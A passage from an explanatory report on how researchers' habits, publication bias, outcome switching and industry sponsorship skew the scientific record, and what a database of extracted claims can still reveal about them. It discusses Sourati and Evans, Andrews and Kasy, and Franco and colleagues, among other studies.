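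This comparison somewhat favours the random data, because the test reactions, like the random training set, had random conditions. The two models disagreed on 23 test reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 worked. In a further round of experiments, the team tried reactions that only one of the models expected to succeed. For two amines, both models had such predictions, and the human-trained model did slightly better (16 of 20, against 12 of 20). For six others, only the random-trained model had any, and at least one worked for each amine. Training on human choices seems to have made the model accurate in a small region and led it to predict failure too often elsewhere.

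Jia and colleagues deliberately leave open why the chemists have these habits. Chemists might favour symmetrical molecules because they find them attractive, for example, or because symmetrical shapes are easier to remember, and both tendencies would skew the data in the same way. In *Rolling the dice again*, two of the team's members, Schrier and Norquist, later described chemists, themselves included, as creatures of habit who keep returning to "magic" recipes. They claim that random choice is a better way to collect data than relying on people, though not that it is the best way.

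### Forecasting discoveries from the people who might make them

If habit and experience steer what researchers test, then knowing the researchers should help to predict what they will test next. Sourati and Evans (2021), in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, and again in a longer version, *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), built a model on this idea. Suppose that a chemist studies ferroelectricity, a kind of reversible electric polarization, and that her co-author once worked with sodium nitrite. She is more likely than a stranger to wonder whether sodium nitrite is ferroelectric. The model turns such connections into predictions as follows:

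1. Take the papers from the five years before the prediction date and build a network in which each paper links its authors to the materials and properties that its title or abstract mentions. Because one paper can link many items at once, the result is called a hypergraph.
2. Start at a property, such as ferroelectricity. Pick a random paper that mentions it, then pick one of that paper's authors or materials, then another paper with that author or material, and continue for up to 20 steps. Do this 250,000 times.
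3. Control how often the walk goes through people with a setting called α, the chance of picking a material relative to the chance of picking an author. At α = 1 the two are equally likely, and at very large values the walk never visits an author.
4. Delete the authors from the finished walks and treat each walk as a sentence made of materials and properties. Train a standard word-embedding model on these sentences, so that items which often occur close together get similar lists of numbers.
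5. Rank all the candidate materials by their similarity to the property, and predict that researchers will discover the top 50.

The distribution of experts enters at steps 2 and 3. Two materials can end up close together because the same people know both, even if no paper has ever mentioned them together. By step 4 the names are gone, but they have already affected which materials are close together. *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs* (2026), which reuses this benchmark, keeps the same indirect paths through authors.

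Sourati and Evans measured precision, the share of the 50 predictions that later came true. What counted as coming true differed between tasks:

| Task | What counted as a discovery | Reported gain in precision |
|---|---|---|
| Energy materials | first paper to mention the material with the property | about 100% over a model trained on the text of abstracts |
| Existing drugs for 100 diseases | drug–disease link confirmed by expert curators | 43% over matching models that used research content alone |
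| COVID-19 vaccines and therapies | a clinical trial of the candidate, whatever its outcome | 260% over a model that used text alone |

Within a year, 36% of the model's candidate COVID-19 treatments had entered trials, compared with 10% of the text-only model's. That is 3.6 times as many, or 260% more, but both versions of the paper elsewhere overstate the gain as "350 to 400%". Entering a trial counted as success, so the model was predicting which treatments researchers would want to test, regardless of whether they worked. One of its correct predictions was progesterone, a hormone with few direct links to coronaviruses in the earlier literature. Researchers tried it partly because fewer women than men were dying of COVID-19. The model's walks had reached it through papers on immunology, virology and sex differences in disease.

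The same network also predicts who will make a discovery. Sourati and Evans ranked authors by how likely a walk was to reach them from a property through a single material. Of the top 50, 40% published a new thermoelectric or ferroelectric material within a year, and 20% published a new photovoltaic one. The model could use the authors' publication records, which a model trying to identify a chemist from a molecule alone would lack.

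These results all depend on author information, which neutral extraction removes. They show that research choices can be predicted from what researchers have worked on and whom they have worked with, but not that the claims alone are enough to predict them.

Some of the runs left the authors out, and these bear more directly on claim databases. With α set so high that the walks ignored people, the method still beat the text-only model by a wide margin, so author information can't account for the whole of the 100% gain. Sourati and Evans think the rest came from ignoring vague words in the abstracts. They also trained a second kind of model, a graph neural network, with and without authors:

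| Property | Precision with authors | Precision without authors |
|---|---|---|
| Thermoelectricity | 62% | 48% |
| Ferroelectricity | 58% | 50% |
| Photovoltaics | 74% | 58% |

Including authors in the network improved precision by 16% to 29% in relative terms, a good deal less than 100%. Without authors, the network links materials and properties that appear in the same paper, which makes it fairly similar to a claim database grouped by source. This suggests that bare claims could predict a fair share of researchers' next topics, though it isn't a clean test because the neural network also started from word embeddings trained on the full abstracts. The author-free walks did well only for properties with a large literature, and author information helped more where papers were scarce.

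### Other reasons for an uneven map

A choice of topic is evidence of a team's goal only if other reasons wouldn't have led almost any team to the same topic.

Cost is the easiest of these reasons to check. Jia and colleagues found no significant price difference between popular and unpopular amines, and major suppliers sold all 55. But they took the prices from one supplier's website in November 2018, and chemists had been making such crystals for over fifty years, so it is harder to find out which amines were cheap or already on the shelf when the habits formed. In other parts of chemistry, cost plainly matters. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?*, which draws on 66,000 automated experiments, reports that price, bulk supply and the effort of purifying the product can all keep chemists from testing a better reagent. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data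 Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* calls chemists' preference for familiar conditions and easily bought reagents a rational strategy, because it makes success more likely.

The instruments and materials available to researchers explain much of why some genes are studied more than others. In *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) modelled the publication counts of 17,353 genes using three properties: how actively tissues use the gene, its evolutionary age, and how specific it is to particular tissues. Activity mattered most, and their estimate implies that a gene one standard deviation more active than average has about 60% more papers, with the other two properties held equal. More active genes are easier to detect, and older genes are more likely to have a counterpart in a mouse or a fly.

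Technical limits explain less of why researchers keep studying the same genes. Stoeger and colleagues estimate that 27% of human genes have never been the focus of a full publication, yet data that could help plan an experiment already exist for 83% of those genes. Research tools can also be available because a gene has already been studied. Of the yes-or-no factors that Richardson and colleagues tested, the best predictor of whether a paper's abstract mentioned a gene identified as a hit was whether a ready-made plasmid (a ring of DNA used to work with a gene) was available from a shared repository. They suspect that this link exists partly because laboratories make plasmids for the genes they already study.

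Medical need is a fairly weak guide to which genes get research money. Stoeger and colleagues predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health had spent on each gene. A model based on the genes' basic properties and the history of research on their animal counterparts reached a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features on known links between genes and diseases raised it only to 0.73, and those disease links alone gave 0.43. Even 0.43 may overstate the role of need. As Eswaran and colleagues point out, heavily studied genes collect more disease links over time, so attention can produce the apparent need.

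The need for Alzheimer's research is clear, yet Richardson and colleagues note that 44% of the genes that a US government initiative had identified as promising targets had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease. The evidence on rare diseases is more ambiguous. Genes linked to them have a median of 88 papers, compared with 139.5 for genes linked to other diseases, but this is roughly what we would expect if researchers measured need by the number of patients.

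Researchers might also avoid less-studied genes to protect their careers. Concern about citations would be a poor reason to do so, because papers on these genes have tended to receive more citations than papers on popular ones since 2001, though Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship for genome-wide studies. Researchers could still avoid the genes because they mistakenly expect fewer citations, and Stoeger and colleagues warn that junior scientists who work on them may face a greater career risk.

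Scientific promise partly explains what researchers choose to study. The most-studied genes are three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show strong signs of biological importance, such as a link to a human trait or a low tolerance for damaging mutations, but they receive about 13 times the attention. The gene C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, yet nobody followed it up until shortly before 2018. Even a popular choice can be underused. Jia and colleagues cite polyethylene glycol, an additive that helps proteins crystallize. It appears in 36% of the entries in the main protein database, although its success rate of 59% would justify using it more often.

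Sourati and Evans tested the promise explanation by reversing their model to look for materials that seemed relevant to a property but were far from the people who study it. If researchers were already pursuing the best candidates, avoiding those researchers should have led to worse ones. As the model moved away from the experts, the chance that anyone would later publish its suggestions fell sharply. The suggestions' average scientific merit did not decline until much later, and for the properties examined it rose above that of published discoveries before it collapsed. The merit scores came from theoretical calculations, such as a thermoelectric material's expected electrical performance or how closely a drug's target proteins are connected to a disease. No laboratory tested the suggestions, and the scores leave out price and toxicity, either of which might have deterred researchers.

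## Which results get published

Researchers call finished studies that are never published the "file drawer." A claim database has no rows for these studies, but their absence can affect the pattern of results in the rows it does have, such as by leaving a cluster of P values just below 0.05. Readers can detect this pattern without the papers' wording or titles, as long as the database keeps each claim's estimate together with a standard error or an exact P value.

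### A model of the file drawer

*Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2019) starts from "latent studies", which are all the studies that researchers have run in a field, published or not. Each latent study's estimate is its true effect, which nobody observes, plus normally distributed noise. The standard error measures how far this noise typically moves the estimate from the true effect.

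The test statistic z is the estimate divided by its standard error. For example, belcitran's lead of 0.9 migraine days had a P value of 0.01, which implies a standard error of about 0.35 days and a z of about 2.6. A result is conventionally called statistically significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

A study with test statistic z then reaches print with probability p(z), the publication probability. This covers everything that happens between the analysis and the journal page, so it mixes the authors' decisions with the editors'. For studies whose true effect is ω standard errors, the published test statistics follow this distribution:

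f(z | ω) = p(z) × φ(z − ω) ÷ E[p(Z) | ω]

The term φ(z − ω) is the bell curve that z would follow if every study were published. Multiplying by p(z) lowers the curve wherever publication is unlikely. The denominator is the average chance of publication for studies with that true effect, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is called a truncated likelihood because it describes only published studies.

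In Andrews and Kasy's running example, a journal publishes every significant result but only one in ten insignificant ones. If it receives 1,000 studies of treatments that do nothing, 50 will be significant by chance. The journal publishes those 50 and 95 of the other 950. Readers therefore see 145 studies, of which 34% are significant, compared with 5% of all the studies. A 95% confidence interval leaves out the true value of zero exactly when the result is significant, so only 66% of the published intervals contain it.

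The same journal distorts the record less when true effects are large, since most studies are then significant anyway:

| True effect, in standard errors | Significant, among all studies | Significant, among published studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 34% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% |
| 2 | 52% | 91% |
| 3 | 85% | 98% |

A high share of significant results is weak evidence that null results went unpublished. If journals published everything and the treatments had a true effect of 1.56 standard errors, 34% of the results would still be significant. To detect selection, we need a pattern that real effects can't produce.

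### Recovering the filter from published numbers

One such pattern is a sudden jump in the distribution of z. Whatever the true effects in a field are, normally distributed noise blurs them, so the distribution across all studies, published or not, must be smooth. Results with a z of 1.97 should be about as common as results with a z of 1.95. If they are much more common among published results, then the probability of publication, p(z), must jump at 1.96 by the same factor as the published distribution. For the journal in the example, published results just above the threshold would be ten times as common as those just below it.

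Anyone could run this test on a pooled database of anonymous claims. But the test only measures p(z) where p(z) jumps, so it would miss a journal whose probability of publishing a result rises gradually with z.

Andrews and Kasy prove that two other methods can recover the whole shape of p(z). The first uses systematic replications, in which new teams repeat a set of published experiments with the same protocols and new participants from the same populations. Suppose that an original study found a z of 2.5 and its replication found 1.0. If the two studies were equally precise, the reverse pair (an original of 1.0 and a replication of 2.5) was just as likely to happen, because both studies measured the same true effect with the same amount of noise. Any imbalance between such pairs in the published record must therefore come from the selection of the originals. If f(a, b) is how often an original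 result of a comes with a replication result of b, then

f(a, b) ÷ f(b, a) = p(a) ÷ p(b)

So if the first pair appears ten times as often as the reverse pair, p(2.5) is ten times p(1.0). Replication teams often use larger samples than the original team, which breaks the symmetry. Andrews and Kasy show how to allow for the difference in noise.

This method assumes that publication depended only on the original result. That assumption is plausible when a project commits to reporting all its replications, but it fails if replicators publish only when they debunk something. The method compares each pair with its reverse instead of counting failed replications, because that count also depends on the size of the true effects. Even without any selection, the chance that a significant result replicates could be as low as 2.5% if every true effect were zero, or close to 100% if every true effect were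 large.

The second method compares precise studies with imprecise ones on the same topic, so it needs no replications. Suppose some migraine trials estimate a drug's advantage with a standard error of 0.2 days and others with a standard error of 0.6 days. If both groups study the same mix of true effects, the imprecise estimates should look like the precise ones plus noise with a variance of 0.6² − 0.2² = 0.32.

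Selection on significance disturbs this relationship. An estimate of only about 0.4 days is significant in a precise trial, while an estimate from an imprecise trial must be about 1.2 days. Small estimates from imprecise trials are therefore published less often, and the imprecise trials that are published show larger effects on average. Researchers can work out p(z) just from how the distribution of published estimates changes with the standard error.

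Andrews and Kasy acknowledge that this method relies on a strong assumption, that a study's precision is unrelated to its true effect. A team that expects a large effect might decide that a small trial is enough. If such teams are usually right, small, imprecise trials will report larger effects even if every result is published. The main evidence for the method is that its estimates were close to those based on replications wherever Andrews and Kasy could use both approaches.

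The first method requires knowing which claims replicate which others, and pooling might destroy that information. The second only requires grouping claims about the same question, which someone could do from the claims' content.

Neither method reveals p(z) itself. Suppose the journal in the example halved both of its publication rates, to 0.5 for significant results and 0.05 for the rest. It would publish half as many papers, but 34% of the results would still be significant and every other pattern would stay the same. The factor of one half appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, so it cancels. Statisticians therefore say that p(z) can be recovered only "up to scale". From published results, researchers can learn that significant results are ten times as likely to be published as other results, but not how many studies went unpublished. Counting those requires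 outside information, such as a registry of trials.

The model also covers some kinds of p-hacking. If researchers run several independent analyses and publish each one only if it is significant, each analysis counts as a latent study and the model otherwise stays the same. But if they run two analyses and always report the more significant one, whether each is reported depends on the other's result, and p depends on the true effect as well as on z. Andrews and Kasy tested for this dependence and never found enough of it to reject their simpler model. Their two replication datasets contain only 18 and 73 studies, though, so the tests could easily have missed it.

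### How strong the selection is

Andrews and Kasy applied the replication method to two projects. One had replicated all 18 laboratory experiments of a certain type published in two leading economics journals between 2011 and 2014. The other had replicated experiments from three psychology journals, 73 of which used suitable statistics. No replications existed for research on the minimum wage, so they compared precise and imprecise estimates. In their working paper (Andrews and Kasy 2017), they also examined trials of mass deworming, but they moved that analysis to an online appendix in the published version.

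| Literature | Kind of result | Chance of publication relative to a significant result (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experiments | not significant at 5% | 0.029 (0.028) |
| Psychology experiments | not significant at 10% | 0.009 (0.005) |
| Psychology experiments | significant at 10% but not at 5% | 0.205 (0.087) |
| Minimum wage | not significant, pointing to job losses | 0.323 (0.094) |
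| Minimum wage | not significant, pointing to job gains | 0.270 (0.111) |
| Minimum wage | significant, pointing to job gains | 0.697 (0.350) |
| Deworming | not significant at 5% | 2.514 (1.869) |

For the minimum wage, the comparison is with significant results that point to job losses.

In experimental economics, significant results were about 34 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 18 original studies, but the lower end of a conventional confidence interval is still a factor of about 12. The method that compares precise and imprecise studies gives a factor of about 26 for the same studies.

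In psychology, the factor is over 100 for results that miss even the 10% level and about 5 for near misses. A version of the model with a single threshold at 5% gives about 42. Another team, which allowed for many effects being exactly zero, got about 200 from the same experiments. All these analyses find strong selection, but the size of the factor depends on assumptions about the true effects.

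Critics argued that some of the psychology replications had departed from the original protocols, which would undermine the method. When Andrews and Kasy used only the replications whose protocols the original authors had approved, they found somewhat weaker selection but otherwise similar results. They also found that more failed replications don't necessarily mean more selection. In psychology, 43 of the 73 pairs had a significant original and an insignificant replication, compared with 8 of the 18 in economics. Based on their model, they attribute this gap mainly to smaller true effects in psychology, although the estimates of those effects are noisy.

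These factors are probably too high for a claim database that records every result in every paper. Both replication projects chose one main result from most papers, and the economics project chose the most important *significant* one. Andrews and Kasy point out that p(z) in the economics data is the chance that a result was published and then selected for replication. A database that included the minor rows of every table would contain more insignificant results. The simple jump test also gives smaller factors on these data, with a jump of 4 at the 5% threshold in economics, and jumps of 7 at the 10% threshold and 2.3 at the 5% threshold in psychology.

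The minimum wage data consist of 1,000 estimates from 37 studies, some of them unpublished working papers. Statistically significant estimates of job losses were about three times as likely to appear as insignificant estimates. Correcting for this selection cut the average estimated effect on employment by about half.

Economists may also have favoured results showing job losses over those showing job gains. A preference for any significant result could come from the general pressure to publish, while a preference for a particular direction suggests that somebody had a stake in the answer. The figure of 0.697 is weak evidence of a preference for job losses, but it is too imprecise to rule out that direction made no difference. It also changes a lot with the method. One alternative analysis gave 0.225, a much stronger preference for job losses, and another gave 1.174, a slight preference for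 job gains.

The deworming estimate is even harder to interpret because it comes from 22 estimates in 20 trials, and its standard error is so large that the data are compatible with no selection. Taken literally, it means that insignificant results were two and a half times as likely to appear in the record as significant ones.

Even clear evidence that publication depends on results doesn't show that anyone behaved badly. In the working paper, Andrews and Kasy consider an editor who wants only to help policymakers who have time to read just a few papers. This editor does best by publishing the results that should change policymakers' minds the most, which means favouring surprising ones. An editor who wants to serve the public and one who wants attention for the journal could therefore both select papers by their results.

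### Studies whose unpublished results are known

Andrews and Kasy had to infer which results went unpublished, but *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) examined unpublished results directly. It used studies from Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), a US program that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers compete for a place, reviewers assess proposals before any data are collected, and the program requires samples large enough to detect the expected effects. Null results in TESS are therefore hard to dismiss as the product of careless or undersized studies.

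Franco and colleagues searched for papers from the experiments that TESS ran from 2002 to 2012, and e-mailed the researchers behind over 100 studies they could find no trace of. They could classify 221 of the 249 experiments by result and by what happened next. They called a result "strong" if the data supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, and "null" if the data supported few or none.

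| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |

Null results made up 22% of the experiments but only 9% of the published ones. Nearly all of the difference arose before submission. Among the studies that were written up, 59% of the null results and 64% of the strong ones were published. Chance could easily explain that gap.

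Twenty-six of the researchers who had abandoned null results explained why in some detail. Fifteen believed that such results had no chance of publication, even when they found them interesting. Nine gave the study a lower priority and moved on to other projects. The remaining two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. A claim database would include those two researchers' published findings and omit their larger studies with null results.

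Turner and colleagues had made a similar comparison for antidepressants in 2008, in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. They checked 74 trials in the FDA's records against the medical literature. Of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive, 37 were published. Only 14 of the other 36 were published, and in Turner and colleagues' opinion 11 of those articles conveyed a positive result. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

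In both cases, favourable results were around three times as likely to be published as unfavourable ones, far below the factor of 34 for experimental economics. The prestige of the economics journals doesn't seem to explain the difference, since strong results in the TESS data were only about twice as likely as null ones to appear in a top journal. A better explanation is that the two approaches measure different things. Franco and colleagues checked whether a whole study was published anywhere, and a study with a null result might still report something significant. The replication projects looked at one main finding per paper, which authors and replicators had usually picked because it was significant.

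The TESS figure could also be unusually low. Franco and colleagues argue that publication bias is unlikely to be milder in the rest of social science, because researchers who have won a competitive place in TESS and collected expensive data have more reason than most to publish whatever they find. So a reasonable guess is that a successful study is about three times as likely as an unsuccessful one to enter a claim database at all. The larger factors are better guides to which findings researchers present as their main results.

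### What economics journals reward

Journals and readers may also reward papers for the kind of evidence they offer. In *Causal Claims in Economics*, Garg and Fetzer (2026) studied this with their own database of claims, extracted from 44,852 working papers dated 1980 to 2023. The papers came from two networks that circulate economists' research before journals publish it. Garg and Fetzer aimed to remove rhetoric and keep the basic structure of each paper's argument, which is close to neutral extraction.

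The extraction has three stages:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, reads the first 30 pages of a paper and summarizes its questions, methods and claims. It does this three times.
2. The model turns each summary into a list of links between concepts, such as "introduction of microfinance → new business creation", and notes how the paper supports each link. It does this three times per summary, which produces nine lists.
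3. Software matches each concept to a code in the standard classification of economic topics. Garg and Fetzer then keep the links that appear in at least four of the nine lists.

A claim graph is a network of concepts joined by arrows. An arrow counts as causal if the paper backs it with one of a few accepted designs for separating cause from correlation. These include randomized trials and difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes changed in places that adopted a policy and places that didn't. The share of causal arrows in the average paper rose from 7.7% in 1990 to 31.7% in 2020.

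The extraction is imperfect. Checked against links drawn only from verbatim excerpts, the most permissive setting had a precision of 78% (the share of extracted links that the excerpts supported) and a recall of 78% (the share of supported links that it found). Stricter settings raised precision to 94% but lowered recall to 42%. Garg and Fetzer call the check a test of self-consistency, since a model also produced the comparison links.

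They then matched the papers to journals and citation counts as of September 2024 and compared papers from the same year. Of the papers, 11.35% had appeared in one of the five most prestigious economics journals. Papers with twice as many causal links were 1.36 percentage points more likely to appear there and had about 11% more citations. Papers with twice as many new causal links, which no earlier paper in the collection had claimed, were 1.71 percentage points more likely to appear there and also had about 11% more citations.

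Links without a causal design had no such benefit. Papers with more of these links were, if anything, less likely to reach a top-five journal, and doubling the number of new ones was associated with about 11% fewer citations. Originality seems to have helped papers mainly when a causal design supported it.

Papers about concepts that were already central to the literature also received more citations, the opposite of the recent pattern for human genes. A model that learned which papers get cited more in one field could therefore be wrong about another.

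These results suggest that economists have an incentive to make causal claims, and that signs of it remain when the prose is removed. The effects are modest, though. Doubling a paper's causal links moves its chance of a top-five journal from about 11% to about 13%, too little to help much in predicting where any single paper will be published. Garg and Fetzer also had to get the journals and citation counts from other sources, so a model trained on the graphs alone would learn which claims economists make but not which ones were rewarded.

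Garg and Fetzer state that they are reporting associations, which could arise in several ways even if journals don't reward causal evidence itself. Their main comparisons adjust for year but not for field, author or university. Since 2000, about 42% of the links in health economics papers have been causal, compared with 13% in macroeconomics. If top journals took more health papers for some other reason, causal links would appear to help papers get into those journals even if editors ignored them. Economists at wealthy universities might also find it easier both to run randomized trials and to publish in top journals.

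Even if editors reward causal designs, economists may have adopted them for other reasons, such as better data, different training or a belief that older methods gave wrong answers. Garg and Fetzer's data come from a period when causal designs were becoming more popular, so the data can't show which economists would drop them if the reward disappeared.

Garg and Fetzer's graphs can't be used to look for the file drawer either. The model extracted the size and statistical significance of effects, but Garg and Fetzer left these out of their main analysis because papers report them so inconsistently. Without them, z can't be calculated, and none of Andrews and Kasy's methods will work. Unlike a database of published articles, working papers include manuscripts that journals later rejected. But they don't include studies that nobody wrote up, and nearly two-thirds of the null results in TESS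 were never written up.

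## Which comparisons and outcomes get reported

Researchers who publish a study still choose which results to report, which one to present as the main result, and what to compare their treatment or method with. Medical researchers should make most of these choices in advance. A trial's protocol, the plan that an ethics committee approves before the trial begins, normally names a primary outcome, which is the main test of the treatment. Researchers usually use it to calculate how many patients they need. All other outcomes are secondary.

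The timing matters because researchers measure many outcomes in one trial. The median was 27 in a set of Danish trials discussed below. If a drug does nothing and its trial has 27 unrelated outcomes, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will favour the drug at the 5% significance level. The true chance is lower because real outcomes overlap, as when pain and sleep improve together. Even so, a team that picks its primary outcome after seeing the data can often find one that makes its drug look good. It can also search through subgroups, such as women or older patients, and through specifications, meaning different ways of running the statistical analysis, and the claim that results from any of these choices can be accurate.

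### Protocols compared with publications

Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, had full access to protocols that outsiders rarely see. They identified 102 randomized trials that the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995 and that had led to journal articles. They compared each protocol with every article reporting that trial's final results. The trials had 3,736 outcomes in total.

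In 82 of the trials, the protocol or the articles named a primary outcome. Of these, 51 (62%) had at least one major discrepancy between the two. Researchers demoted a primary outcome in 26 trials and left one out in 20. One team, for example, demoted the percentage of patients with severe bleeding in the brain. In 12 trials researchers promoted a lesser outcome to primary, and in 11 they introduced a primary outcome that the protocol had not mentioned. Some trials appear in more than one of these counts. None of the teams told readers that the plan had changed.

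It is less clear that the authors switched outcomes to get better results. The changes favoured significant results in 16 trials, nonsignificant ones in 14, and both in another 11. The direction is unknown for the remaining ten because the missing results never became available. Chan and colleagues suggest that authors might have wanted some of the nonsignificant results, for example because a significant result would have favoured the control treatment or because they hoped to find no difference in side effects. These explanations are plausible, but the data don't test them.

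There is stronger evidence that significance affects how fully authors report an outcome. Chan and colleagues counted an outcome as fully reported if the articles gave enough numbers to include it in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant benefits as for nonsignificant ones (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.0). That would be the ratio if, for example, 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the rest were fully reported. For harms, the ratio was 4.7, though it rests on only 18 trials and could be anywhere from 1.8 to 12. The team also asked the researchers whether they had left out any outcomes. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said they had not, but the documents showed unreported outcomes in all 42 cases.

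An exploratory analysis found no link between the size of this bias and who funded the trial. As with the unpublished psychotherapy trials, missing results don't show that a company was involved.

The 62% figure is at the high end. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which the share of studies with a changed, new or missing primary outcome ranged from 40% to 62%. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* includes a 2008 comparison by Al-Marzouki in which 11 of 37 trials (30%) had a major discrepancy. Medical journals later began to require authors to register a trial before enrolling anyone, but according to *Comparison of primary endpoints between publications, registries, and protocols*, selective outcome reporting remained common among registered trials. All these figures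 date from before 2020, so current rates may differ.

Authors also depart from their plans for subgroups and analyses. In Al-Marzouki's sample, 18 of the 37 protocols mentioned subgroup analyses, but 28 of the 37 reports contained them. Only one protocol gave reasons for its choice of subgroups. The review also covers another 2008 comparison, by Chan, in which 25 of 42 trials had unacknowledged differences between the planned and reported analyses of the primary outcome. In a typical case, researchers plan to count everyone who entered the trial but report results only for the patients who kept to their treatment.

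Readers can detect an outcome switch in a claim database only if it records the outcome's exact definition, its rank in the article and its rank in the protocol. The articles supply only the first two, so someone has to link each trial to its protocol or registration. If the extractor leaves out the rank, a demoted outcome and its replacement appear as two equal rows, and readers can't see the switch. To show analysis choices, the database also needs fields for which patients were counted and which variables were adjusted for.

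The database has no row for an outcome that a trial didn't report, but readers can sometimes infer the omission from other trials. If forty migraine trials report pain and the belcitran trial doesn't, readers can notice the gap as long as the database shows which rows belong to the same trial.

An extractor could also make the bias worse. Authors sometimes describe a disappointing outcome as "not significant" without giving numbers. A database that accepted only claims with an estimate and a standard error would discard these results and keep the significant ones.

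### Trials in which the sponsor's drug wins

A team can follow its protocol exactly and still run an unfair trial, because the protocol itself may specify a weak comparison drug or a poor dose. Researchers have looked for this by comparing who paid for each trial with which drug did better.

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected 30 abstracts of trials that compared two or more second-generation antipsychotics (newer drugs for schizophrenia) and were funded by the maker of one of them. They replaced the drugs' names with letters and hid the doses. Two physicians who didn't know the sponsors then judged which drug came out ahead in each abstract.

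The sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%), including 19 of the 21 that had been peer reviewed. The two physicians agreed on the winner every time. The physicians read the conclusions as well as the numbers, so part of the 90% may reflect flattering wording that neutral extraction would remove.

In *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015) examined a larger sample and judged the trials' results instead of the abstracts' conclusions. They screened a random half of the randomized trials listed in PubMed for 2011 and found 319 that compared active treatments and had at least 100 participants. Companies had funded 182 of the 319 trials, and those 182 included 82% of the participants. Results favoured the experimental treatment in 83% of the company-funded trials, compared with 59% of those with only nonprofit funding. Industry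 funding still predicted favourable results after the researchers adjusted for trial design and sample size.

The companies' success comes partly from what they set out to prove. A noninferiority trial tests whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and an equivalence trial tests whether the two differ by no more than a set amount. Flacco and colleagues counted a trial as favourable if it showed either. Of the 57 company-funded trials with these designs, 55 were favourable.

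How much a noninferiority result means depends on the margin, which is how much worse the new drug can be and still pass. Heres and colleagues criticise trials that accepted about 60% of the rival's effect as noninferior. If ordanil prevents 3.2 migraine days a month, belcitran could pass under that rule if the trial ruled out a benefit of less than about 1.9 days. Readers can't tell this from a record that lists only "belcitran was noninferior to ordanil" and leaves out the margin.

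Companies could reduce suspicion by sponsoring trials with their rivals, but they rarely do. In Flacco and colleagues' sample, only three trials had two sponsors whose drugs competed against each other. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* examined 577 trials involving the 15 companies with the most registered trials and found that 82% had a single industry sponsor.

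To reproduce these counts from a claim database, a reader needs to know both treatments, which one was experimental, the design, the main result and the funder. Deleting the funder would not hide much. Flacco and colleagues often had to work out which company owned a drug from its name, using reference books, company websites and sometimes Wikipedia. In Heres and colleagues' sample, guessing that the winning drug's manufacturer had paid for the trial would have been right 27 times out of 30.

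Deleting the comparator would hide far more. The claim "Belcitran prevented 4.1 migraine days a month" is accurate, but readers can't tell from it that researchers chose to test belcitran against ordanil.

### Two trials of the same two drugs

Eli Lilly makes olanzapine and Janssen makes risperidone, both second-generation antipsychotics, and each company has backed a trial in which its own drug did better. Lilly's trial came first, and Tran, Hamilton and colleagues (1997) reported it in *Double-blind comparison of olanzapine versus risperidone in the treatment of schizophrenia*. The Pharma Letter's *Lilly's Zyprexa more effective than Risperdal* gives the doses.

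| | Lilly's trial | Janssen's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and length | 339 for 28 weeks | 377 for 8 weeks |
| Risperidone allowed (average) | 4–12 mg a day (7.2) | 2–6 mg a day (4.8) |
| Olanzapine allowed (average) | 10–20 mg a day (17.2) | 5–20 mg a day (12.4) |
| Symptoms | Olanzapine better on negative symptoms and on the share of patients whose total symptom score fell by at least 40% | Risperidone better on positive symptoms and on anxiety and depression, among patients who finished; the drugs were similar on most other comparisons |
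| Side effects | Fewer movement problems and less sexual dysfunction with olanzapine | Less weight gain with risperidone |

Positive symptoms are additions to normal experience, such as hallucinations, while negative symptoms are losses, such as a lack of motivation. The two trials therefore don't contradict each other. Olanzapine at about 17 mg can work better than risperidone at about 7 mg on negative symptoms over 28 weeks, and risperidone at about 5 mg can work better than olanzapine at about 12 mg on positive symptoms over eight weeks.

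The doses may explain part of the difference. According to Heres and colleagues, studies in the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses cause more movement problems without working better. They describe 20 mg as the most effective dose of olanzapine. In Lilly's trial, patients on olanzapine therefore took fairly close to the best dose, while some patients on risperidone could receive more than was useful. In Janssen's trial, the risperidone dose was near the lower end of its best range, and the average olanzapine dose was well below 20 mg.

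Lilly may not have planned this advantage. Heres and colleagues think the evidence on risperidone's best dose was probably not yet available to the researchers who ran the earliest trials, including Lilly's. They are more critical of later trials that still allowed high doses. They note that Janssen's own trials used 2 to 6 mg of risperidone, while its competitors consistently used more.

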